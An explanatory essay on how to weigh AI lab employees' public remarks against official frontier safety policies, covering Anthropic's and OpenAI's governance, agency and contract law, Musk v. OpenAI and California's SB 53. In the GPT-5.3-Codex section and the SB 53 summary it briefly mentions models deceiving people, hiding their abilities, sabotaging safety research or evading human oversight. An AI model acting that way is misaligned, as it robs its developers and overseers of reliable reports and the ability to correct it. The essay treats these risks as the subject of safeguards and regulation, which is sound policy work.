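# How outsiders should weigh statements by individual AI lab staff against official safety policy

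## Who speaks for an AI developer, and what it means to be bound

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will then apply. Such a policy is called a framework in laws and by some of the companies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of the twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve policies include provisions for updating them, and eight include conditions under which the company would halt the development of a model.

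People who work at these companies also talk about safety in interviews, at conferences and on social media, and their accounts sometimes differ from the policy and from one another. Legislators, customers and journalists have to judge whose statements commit the company and how informative the others are.

Tarn Labs, a fictional developer, illustrates the difficulty. Its safety policy says that if tests show a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, Tarn will not release the model until it has filters that outside testers have tried and failed to get round. The policy's amendment clause lets the board change any rule if the chief executive proposes it, and requires Tarn to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. In March, a researcher who works on the filters tells a conference audience that Tarn "will pause" if they are not ready. In April, the chief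 executive tells an interviewer that Tarn will not fall behind its rivals. In May, tests show that a model can give the help described in the policy, the filters are unfinished, and a competitor announces a release date.

The policy and the two remarks conflict less than they seem to. Tarn's rule covers only release, not training, so if the researcher meant that all work on the model would stop, she described more than the rule requires. The chief executive didn't mention any model or safeguard. If the board amended the rule on a Monday and Tarn released the model the next day, Tarn would have broken no rule and the chief executive would have done what he said. Only the researcher's statement would have turned out false, although she may have been the most candid.

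### Speakers and documents

Tarn's researcher knows things about the filters that the chief executive may not, such as which attacks got through last week, but she has no say over the release. Researchers often add that their views are not their employer's, which makes their remarks personal-capacity statements. A policy lead, who drafts the safety policy or explains it to governments, can report what the drafters meant by a clause and which alternatives they rejected, but someone else decides whether to adopt the text.

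Executives make the decisions or propose them to the board. A chief executive who predicts what the company will do is partly predicting his own conduct, so his forecast carries information that a researcher's does not. But he is also addressing investors, recruits and competitors, and may choose his words for any of them. The board can overrule him but seldom speaks in public except through documents. A spokesperson has the company's permission to speak, but usually about matters that other people know at first hand. A former employee no longer has a manager there to please, but has no power over the company and has inside knowledge only up to the day they left.

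The documents vary as much. A model safety report, which many companies call a system card, describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, has chapters on threat modelling, monitoring and outside testing. A blog post can fall between a personal and a corporate statement. Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* under their own names on Google's official blog. A contract gives rights to the other party. A regulatory filing goes to an agency that may check it, and a prospectus describes the business and its risks to prospective investors.

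An outsider who reads only the safety policy will miss some promises. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the update log for its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Detailed plans are also not necessarily promises. In October 2024 the company described its planned safeguards at length, including patching schedules and sweeps for listening devices, but labelled all of it "non-binding descriptions".

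### Who controls the policy at Anthropic and OpenAI

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed no later version on its policy page, which was last updated on December 2.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. On August 18, 2026, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it was still applying the framework to its newest model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The announcements from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no replacement, so version 2 appears to remain in force.

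Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who can appoint members of the company's board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of internal safety leaders. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms.

| Power | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves, in consultation with the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
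| Interpret it | The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff | The Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model |
| Decide on a release | The chief executive and the officer | The chief executive or a delegate, who may accept the remaining risk |
| Step in from above | The board and the Trust must approve a risk report when the case for going ahead leans heavily on rivals' models being as risky | The board may reverse a decision or order a different course |

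No researcher appears in the table, unless they sit on the advisory group or hold the officer's post. OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advisory group's recommendation, and OpenAI notes in the framework that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same procedure. Anthropic's chief executive needs the officer's agreement to release a model and the board's to amend the policy. A remark by OpenAI's chief executive in an interview about keeping up with rivals is therefore better evidence of the company's next decision than the same remark by Anthropic's would be, because fewer other people have to agree. We can't tell from the text how independently the officer or the directors would act under pressure.

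Neither company lists a power to waive a rule outright, but both have softer ways to depart from their written policies. Anthropic commits either to follow the safeguards described in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations, so a deviation it discloses is within the policy. OpenAI has an escape clause that allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

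In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has different people in charge. It sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The advisory group, the general counsel and several other officers may propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited see material changes "for oversight", a weaker word than approval. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

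Anthropic may publish an amendment on the day it takes effect. OpenAI gives itself up to 30 days after a material update to publish the changes to its governance framework, so the public could be reading superseded rules for some weeks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. The first of those five, in February, was a complete rewrite, so an employee's accurate description of the policy in January was out of date by March.

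### Three senses of "bound"

A company is legally bound when a court or regulator can make it act or penalise it for not acting. Voluntary safety policies are mostly not binding in this way at first, and Anthropic calls its own a "voluntary framework". Legislation can turn a company's own commitments into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

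It therefore matters which document contains the sentence. Anthropic addresses the act's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI has designated its governance framework for that purpose. The policy that staff discuss on stage may not be the one a regulator would consult. The name "OpenAI" can also be ambiguous here, because OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in Europe.

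Reputation can bind a company where no law does, if breaking its word would lose it customers, recruits or goodwill in government. Anthropic openly relies on this pressure for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety improvements. It describes the items as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which it will publicly grade itself. The pressure works only if outsiders can recognise a failure, which is much easier when a rule requires testing every three months than when it requires "a strong argument" for safety.

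A policy may also bind staff in the sense that they plan around it and expect trouble if they ignore it. Anthropic's first policy required testing every three months. The company later reported that it had finished one round three days late, and that the interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. It then lengthened the interval to six months. The account is the company's own and the lapse was small, but it is reasonable evidence that a rule that no court enforced changed how staff spent their time. It is equally evidence that the company could loosen a rule it found inconvenient, though here it published a technical reason. Both developers also have channels through which staff can report breaches, and Anthropic's board receives a summary every quarter.

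Tarn's researcher may be right that her colleagues treat a pause as settled, and she may have seen the project plan that assumes one. But her statement probably gives nobody a legal claim unless Tarn's own conduct led the audience to believe that she could commit the company, which lawyers call apparent authority. If Tarn does not pause, the damage to its reputation will depend roughly on how widely people noticed her remark and took it for the company's word. Conversely, a clause in a filing can be fully enforceable even if nobody on the filter team has ever read it.

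### Four kinds of statement

Whether to believe a speaker also depends on what kind of claim she is making. "Outside testers broke the filters last week" is a report of fact, which is true or false when she says it. "The filters aren't good enough" is an opinion, and informed colleagues could disagree with it. "I expect we'll pause" is a forecast, so if the lab goes ahead, she was mistaken but has wronged no one. "We undertake to pause" is a promise, and going ahead would break it.

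"We will pause" can express either of the last two. A useful test is whether the speaker controls the outcome. Tarn's researcher does not, so her sentence is best read as a forecast, or as a loose report of what the policy required in March. An outsider can ask whether she based it on the policy's text, a decision she witnessed, or the mood of the team.

Careful drafters use different verbs for promises and forecasts. In the part of its policy that covers widely known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections. It only forecasts that it will keep meeting a more demanding standard, writing that it "expects" to do so but cannot give guarantees. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the capability level it calls Critical. That forecast proved wrong on September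 1, 2026, when OpenAI placed its model Astra at that level for cybersecurity while still citing the April 2025 version, but OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first.

A single announcement can mix reports of fact with promises. At the August briefing, according to Axios, OpenAI said that it had paused two weeks of one type of training and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. People inside the company could confirm or deny those reports of fact. OpenAI also said that a significant number of research workloads would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. That is closer to a promise, and the company controls both the pause and the standard.

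An employee can be the best available source on a fact and still have no power to promise anything for the company. Employees learn facts through their work. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's staff may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Reading a report does not give an employee authority to commit the company, which comes from the board and from the rules on who decides. Outside assessors still have reason to treat staff as witnesses, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, include a heading for "Employee discussions and attestation".

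Seniority is a poor guide when the dispute is over a fact. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Someone who had worked on the team through July could say who was still doing which job, and that would be better evidence than either the headline or the denial. But an employee sees only part of the company. Until July 2026 all of Anthropic's regular-clearance staff were to receive the unredacted risk reports. Now most may get a redacted version, and an employee who gets that version could be unaware of a risk that the full report describes.

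Everyone can make promises about their own conduct. Tarn's board can amend the policy only if the chief executive proposes it, so he could promise never to propose weakening the filter rule, and that would stop the board from weakening it for as long as he held the job. The researcher could promise to report a breach to the board, or to resign if Tarn released the model without the filters, but she cannot promise that Tarn will wait.

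## When an employee's words bind the company under agency and contract law

A company can act only through people, so courts need rules for deciding whose acts count as the company's. In the United States, these rules are called agency law, and judges have developed them case by case. The person who acts is the agent, and the person or company she acts for is the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the best-known summary of the rules. No legislature enacted it, but judges often follow it.

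Anyone who wants to hold an AI developer to an employee's promise must show that the employee had authority to make it or that the company later adopted it. The promise must also be legally enforceable. A researcher's remarks about safety usually don't bind the company because the researcher lacks the authority to make promises on its behalf. Courts usually won't enforce promises made to the public, even by the chief executive.

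### Actual and apparent authority

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to act when she reasonably believes, from what the company has conveyed to her, that it wishes her to do so. Tarn Labs, the invented developer, gave its researcher permission to describe her filters at a conference, but she would have had authority to commit Tarn only if her managers had led her to reasonably believe that she could settle its release plans with the audience. Tarn's chief executive also lacks actual authority to change the filter rule in an interview, because the amendment clause leaves that decision to the board.

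Open Casebook's teaching text *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the outsider's. Under sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the Restatement, the outsider must reasonably believe that the speaker may act for the company, and that belief must be "traceable" to something the company itself said or did. The speaker's own assurance that she has authority is not enough. *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, likewise states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". It also requires the claimant to prove that she justifiably relied on the company's conduct and was harmed as a result. The Restatement does not require such harm for apparent authority, so the result could depend on which test a court applies.

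The audience's case would be no stronger if Tarn's researcher had told them "I speak for Tarn on this". Their belief that she spoke for the company has to be traceable to Tarn itself, as it would be if Tarn had advertised the session as the announcement of its release commitments.

The company gives an employee her job title, so the title counts as the company's conduct, and outsiders may usually assume that she has the powers that normally go with her post. A research scientist does not normally have power over release dates. A head of policy is a harder case. An official negotiating with her could reasonably think that she may state Tarn's position on a draft law, but probably not that she can keep a model off the market.

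A statement on a company blog is easier to attribute to the company, because someone in charge of the site chose to publish it. The byline still matters, and a reader could fairly take Dragan and Popa's signed post as Google's account of its safeguards without taking every sentence as a binding promise. A "views my own" notice makes a statement harder to attribute to the company, because an audience can hardly believe a speaker has authority she has just disclaimed. The notice would count for less if Tarn's press office sent her post to reporters as the company's response.

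A published policy can also limit apparent authority. Someone who has read Tarn's amendment clause has little reason to think that anyone can change the filter rule by announcing it on stage, and the same is true for readers of Anthropic's policy. A listener would have a better argument that OpenAI's chief executive could commit the company to a new safeguard by announcing it, because he can change OpenAI's framework without the board. OpenAI could reply that the advisory group has to review the change first.

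Silence carries some risk for the company. Under section 2.05, a company that never suggested the speaker had authority can still be liable if it knows that others believe she has it, knows that they may act on the belief, and takes no reasonable steps to correct them. Those people must also have changed their position to their detriment. Some state statutes use broader wording. The South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined* covers any belief about authority that the principal causes or allows "by want of ordinary care", and California's Civil Code has almost the same wording. If a hospital told Tarn's sales staff that it was signing a contract because of the researcher's talk, Tarn would be unwise not to correct the hospital before it signed.

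Apparent authority can also continue after an employee leaves. Under section 3.11, it lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the employee still has authority to act for the company. If Tarn dismissed its head of policy without telling the agency she had been negotiating with, a promise she made to the agency the next day might still count as Tarn's. The rule would not help someone who had read about her departure in the news.

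### What a chief executive can promise

Courts presume that a chief executive has authority to make contracts in the ordinary course of business. For an AI developer, these include contracts to hire staff, rent computing capacity and sell access to models. A merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or a change to the corporate charter needs approval from the board and usually the shareholders.

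For many promises, it is harder to tell whether they bind the company. In *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959), Bernard Lee said that the company's president had recruited him in 1920 by promising a pension of up to $1,500 a year from the age of 60, even if he no longer worked there. The company dismissed him before he reached that age and denied that its president could make such a promise alone. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that a president cannot commit a company to extraordinary contracts without the board. But it thought a jury could reasonably find that this pension was an ordinary way of recruiting a manager.

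By the same reasoning, a chief executive could probably promise one customer that a particular model will stay unavailable until July. A standing promise to stop development whenever safeguards fall short could end the company's main business, and a court might well call it extraordinary. When Tarn's chief executive said that Tarn will not fall behind its rivals, he was describing a strategy, which he needs nobody's permission to do.

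### Ratification

A company can also accept a promise that an employee made without authority. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, it ratifies an act by consenting to the legal consequences, either in words or through conduct from which others may reasonably infer consent. The act then has the same effect as if the employee had actual authority from the start. The company must know the important facts, and it cannot accept the favourable parts of a transaction and reject the rest.

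When a company keeps the benefit of an unauthorized promise, that is often the clearest evidence that it consented to the promise. Suppose a Tarn salesman told a customer, without permission, that Tarn would delay a model. If Tarn learned that the customer had paid because of this promise and still kept the money, a court could infer that Tarn had accepted the promise.

The case for ratification is weaker for the researcher's conference talk. A manager who replied "great talk" would not have ratified anything. Tarn would have come close to ratifying her statement if its official account had reposted the clip with the words "this is our commitment", provided that she had presented herself as speaking for Tarn. A company can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, on its behalf. If she had said that she spoke for herself, a court would have to consider whether Tarn had made a new promise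 of its own by reposting her words.

### What an authorised promise still needs

Even a promise with the board's full authority may be unenforceable. A court has to be able to tell what the company promised, and it normally looks for an exchange in which each side gives something in return. "We will pause" leaves open what would stop, for how long, and who would decide that work could resume. Tarn's written rule is much more definite, since it names the safeguard and the test that the safeguard must pass. But nobody gave Tarn anything in return for the rule, and the board can change it. Courts are unlikely to enforce a promise that the company can withdraw at will.

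Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if the company received nothing in exchange. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court may enforce a promise if the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy as justice requires, for instance by ordering the company to repay the claimant's losses instead of carrying out its promise.

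A claim of this kind still fails without a promise, as one against General Motors did. In 1988 the company asked the Township of Ypsilanti, in Michigan, for a tax reduction for a project at its Willow Run car plant. The plant's manager told a public hearing that the project, together with favourable demand, would allow the plant to continue production and keep its workers employed. The township granted the reduction. When General Motors later decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge relied on promissory estoppel to order it not to. The state's appeals court reversed that decision in 1993. It found that the manager had promised nothing and had used the kind of hyperbole common among companies seeking a concession.

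The township was a single, identifiable listener, and it had given up tax revenue. A conference audience or the readers of a safety policy are in a weaker position, since most of them give nothing in return for the company's promise and do nothing differently because of it. Someone who did act on the promise has to show what she lost by doing so and why she was entitled to rely on a text that the company had kept the right to amend. Her reliance is harder to justify if the company has labelled the text non-binding, as Anthropic did with its planned safeguards. Someone harmed by a model may never have heard of the promise, and would more naturally sue over the harm itself. Statutes on misleading statements, which do not depend on contract, may cover some of these cases.

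The claimant also needs standing, the right to bring the case. In contract law that usually means being a party to the agreement or someone the parties intended to benefit. A business customer whose contract with Tarn incorporated the safety policy would qualify. A testing firm might also qualify if it turned down other work after Tarn's chief executive wrote that Tarn would hold the release until the firm reported. He probably had authority to make that arrangement, the condition is clear, and the firm lost income by relying on it. Even so, a court might award the lost income and let the release go ahead.

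A promise to the public can occasionally bind a company. In the English case of *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show that it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the product as directed and caught influenza, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. American courts treat public offers of rewards in much the same way. If an AI developer offered $10,000 to the first person to get round its filters, it would owe the money to whoever first did so on the published terms. Safety policies rarely have this structure, because readers don't have to do anything in return for the company's promises.

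English law gives less protection than American law to people who relied on a promise without giving anything in return. In England, promissory estoppel normally stops a party from going back on a promise not to enforce its existing rights, but it does not normally create a new claim. In the European Union, some consumers can instead use the 2019 directive on digital content. Under the directive, public statements made by the seller or on its behalf help determine what buyers may reasonably expect of the product, unless the seller shows that it corrected the statement in time or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase. EU company law also generally prevents a company from relying on internal limits to the powers of its governing bodies against outsiders, even if it has disclosed them. A published amendment clause might therefore protect a European company less than it would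 protect an American one.

### An employee's words as evidence

An employee's statement can be evidence against her employer in court even if she has no authority to bind the company. American courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)(D), a statement offered against a company is not hearsay if the company's agent or employee made it about a matter within the scope of her job while she still held that job. The party offering the statement doesn't have to show that the company allowed her to speak, but it does need evidence beyond the statement itself to prove what her job was.

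Suppose Tarn released the model with unfinished filters, someone it harmed sued for negligence, and Tarn's lawyers said the company had thought the filters adequate. The researcher's conference remark would probably be admissible as evidence that the people who built the filters saw unfinished ones as a reason to wait. An email in which she wrote that attacks were getting through would help the claimant more. A "views my own" notice would probably make no difference, since the rule depends on what the statement is about, not on whether she had permission to make it. The same remark might fall outside the rule if a colleague in recruitment made it, and would fall outside it if the researcher made it a week after resigning. Tarn could still call witnesses to contradict her.

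Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft provides a real example. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an internal email that he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Although he made no promise, the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists another line from that email among the evidence from which a jury could conclude that Microsoft knew of OpenAI's alleged breach of duty.

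Press reports of what employees said are much less useful in court. Musk's company xAI relied on three newspaper articles as evidence that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its rivals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls such articles "classic hearsay" and gives them little weight. xAI could not produce a supporting declaration from any investor, and Altman filed a declaration denying the claim. A journalist's recording of a researcher would avoid part of this problem.

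### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's case concerned OpenAI's structure, not the safeguards on a particular model, but he had advantages that a reader of a safety policy would lack. He had given the organisation about $38 million, and its leaders had written to reassure him personally. Those leaders were founders who ran the organisation, so their authority was not the main issue.

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk said he gave on two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. Altman and OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

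No contract or gift document set out any conditions on Musk's funding. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that this was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). Musk therefore relied mainly on emails. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", and Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Taken literally, Altman's reply described his attitude and contained no promise. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation was a formal document, but it said only that the company would "seek to" open source its technology "when applicable".

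When the judge refused an injunction in March 2025, she called Musk's chances of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up". A charitable trust requires the recipient of a gift to use it for a particular charitable purpose. The emails contained reassurances, but OpenAI had evidence suggesting that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

Brockman's private notes provided more evidence. In November 2017 he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a public mission. Under California law, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it misrepresents a fact, his own intention, and can be liable for fraud. The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. They are also consistent with Brockman trying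 to avoid a promise he might break. In either case, they are better evidence of what he intended than anything he told Musk.

OpenAI (2025) asked the court to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied partly on an earlier California case in which a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The court let the donor sue because the university had failed to appoint anyone qualified. The judge held that Musk could also sue as a donor, although he had given through intermediaries. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached his conditions to the gifts. California courts have been more wary of suits by the general public, because they want to protect charities from harassment. Someone who merely approved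 of OpenAI's founding mission would have had a much weaker claim to standing.

Fortune (2026) reported that, by the eve of the trial, two claims were left for the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The court had earlier made Musk choose between claims, and he had dropped one for breach of an implied contract, so the jury never had to decide whether the emails amounted to a contract. Over three weeks, it still heard from both sides about broken promises. Musk told the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity", and Altman testified that Musk had "not come through on his promises".

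On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had filed suit in August 2024. He had two years to sue for unjust enrichment and, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), three years to sue over the nonprofit structure. Each period began when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. Altman had sent him the terms of a for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

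Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change, so he could not have discovered the truth before 2023. The jury did not accept this. Someone who relied on a safety policy could face the same difficulty if the company weakened it over several published versions, because each version would have given her another chance to notice.

The verdict did not settle the dispute over the promises, because the jury answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). No court decided whether the founders had created a charitable trust. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, conclude that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. State attorneys general can also enforce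 charitable trusts, and those of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before it completed its reorganisation in October 2025.

The day after the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when he should have known is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July he won an order that could bring his separate antitrust claims before the court, but those claims concern competition. Unless the appeals court overturns the finding on timing, no court in this case will have to decide whether OpenAI's founders promised Musk anything.

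## Laws that punish misleading safety statements

To win his case, Elon Musk had to show that OpenAI's founders had promised him something and that he had sued in time. Someone who brings a case under a law against misleading statements often doesn't have to prove a promise. The company may be liable if what it said differs from the facts in a way that matters.

These laws work best on reports of fact. If Tarn Labs, the invented developer, announces that outside testers failed to get round its filters when they succeeded, the statement is false when Tarn makes it. If Tarn announces that it will pause and later doesn't, it misled people only if, at the time of the announcement, it didn't intend to pause or had no good reason to expect that it would. Even then, a court will rarely make Tarn pause. It is more likely to impose a penalty, award compensation or order Tarn to stop making the claim.

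### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the act, requires a large developer to publish a framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it. The framework must describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models internally, including a model evading human oversight. The act doesn't prescribe any thresholds or safeguards. A company may weaken its framework if it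 publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, considers this a very low bar. He summarises the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Subdivision (e) bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The ban would not cover a false claim about how often a chatbot flatters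 its users.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A Tarn manager who sincerely believed that the filter tests were complete, but never asked the testers, would meet only the first condition. The exception covers only statements, so a company that breaks its own framework through an honest misreading has still broken it. The misreading might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

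The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Customers, rivals and the public have no claim under these provisions. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that makes a misleading statement apparently faces no fine under the act. For large developers, the fine is tiny relative to revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A court might count repeated statements as separate violations, but the act does not specify how to count them. A public finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably cost it more than the penalty.

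### When an employee's post is the developer's statement

The act bans certain statements by a "frontier developer" but doesn't explain when an employee's words count as the developer's. No court seems to have decided this. A judge would probably apply agency law, including the rules on apparent authority, and ask whether the employee was speaking for the company or as part of her job.

Suppose Tarn's researcher writes on her personal account that the filters have never failed, and she is wrong. She is not a frontier developer, and speaking to the public is not her job, so probably nobody has violated the act. If Tarn puts the same sentence in a model's safety report, the statement is Tarn's. The statement is probably also Tarn's if its press office drafts the sentence and asks her to post it, since a company could otherwise avoid the ban by sending false claims through its staff. A violation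 is more likely when a policy lead misdescribes the filters to legislators than when the researcher posts on her own, because briefing legislators is the policy lead's job.

A chief executive's personal account is harder to separate from the company. In 2013 Tesla told investors that it might announce important information through Elon Musk's Twitter account. When Musk wrote in 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against both, accusing Tesla of lacking proper controls over his posts. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. That case arose under securities law, but the same kind of facts would matter under SB 53. A developer that routinely announces safety decisions through its chief executive's account will struggle to argue that the account is personal if a post turns out to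 be false.

### Whether the ban encourages silence

Critics can object that the ban rewards developers for publishing only the legal minimum and keeping researchers away from audiences, because a company can't mislead anyone with a statement it never makes. Every additional detail about a safeguard gives the attorney general something to check. Company lawyers can review a system card line by line, but they can't review a researcher's answer to an audience question in advance. The easiest precaution is to forbid researchers to answer, which would deprive outsiders of some of their best information.

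The exception protects an honest and reasonable answer, even if it proves wrong. The act also limits how much a large developer can withhold. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

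The reply is stronger against the fear of a penalty than against the fear of an investigation. In an investigation, a company might have to hand over internal messages to show that its statement was reasonable. Mandatory summaries also can't replace a researcher's remark that an attack got through last week. But her personal remarks probably fall outside the ban anyway, and the act separately protects some employees who report serious dangers. A company that silenced its researchers because of subdivision (e) would give up a good deal of credibility to avoid a small legal risk. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any companies have done so in the act's first year.

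### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. Sam Altman posted that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. Some are meant to prevent misuse, for example by giving only trusted users access to the model's strongest abilities. Others are meant to deal with misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions by deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The framework links the misalignment safeguards to large-scale deployment inside the company.

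The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It argued that the model's "high" rating for cyber capability triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI didn't appear to have implemented them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI had written in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify it.

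Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, supported its judgement, but has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

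A company's interpretation of its own rule is more persuasive if published before the company had a reason to want it. OpenAI published this one together with the model whose compliance depended on it. If the safety report changed the rule, OpenAI arguably owed the public a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It owed nothing further if the report only explained the rule's existing meaning. A judge enforcing SB 53 would not have to accept the Safety Advisory Group's view of what the framework covers.

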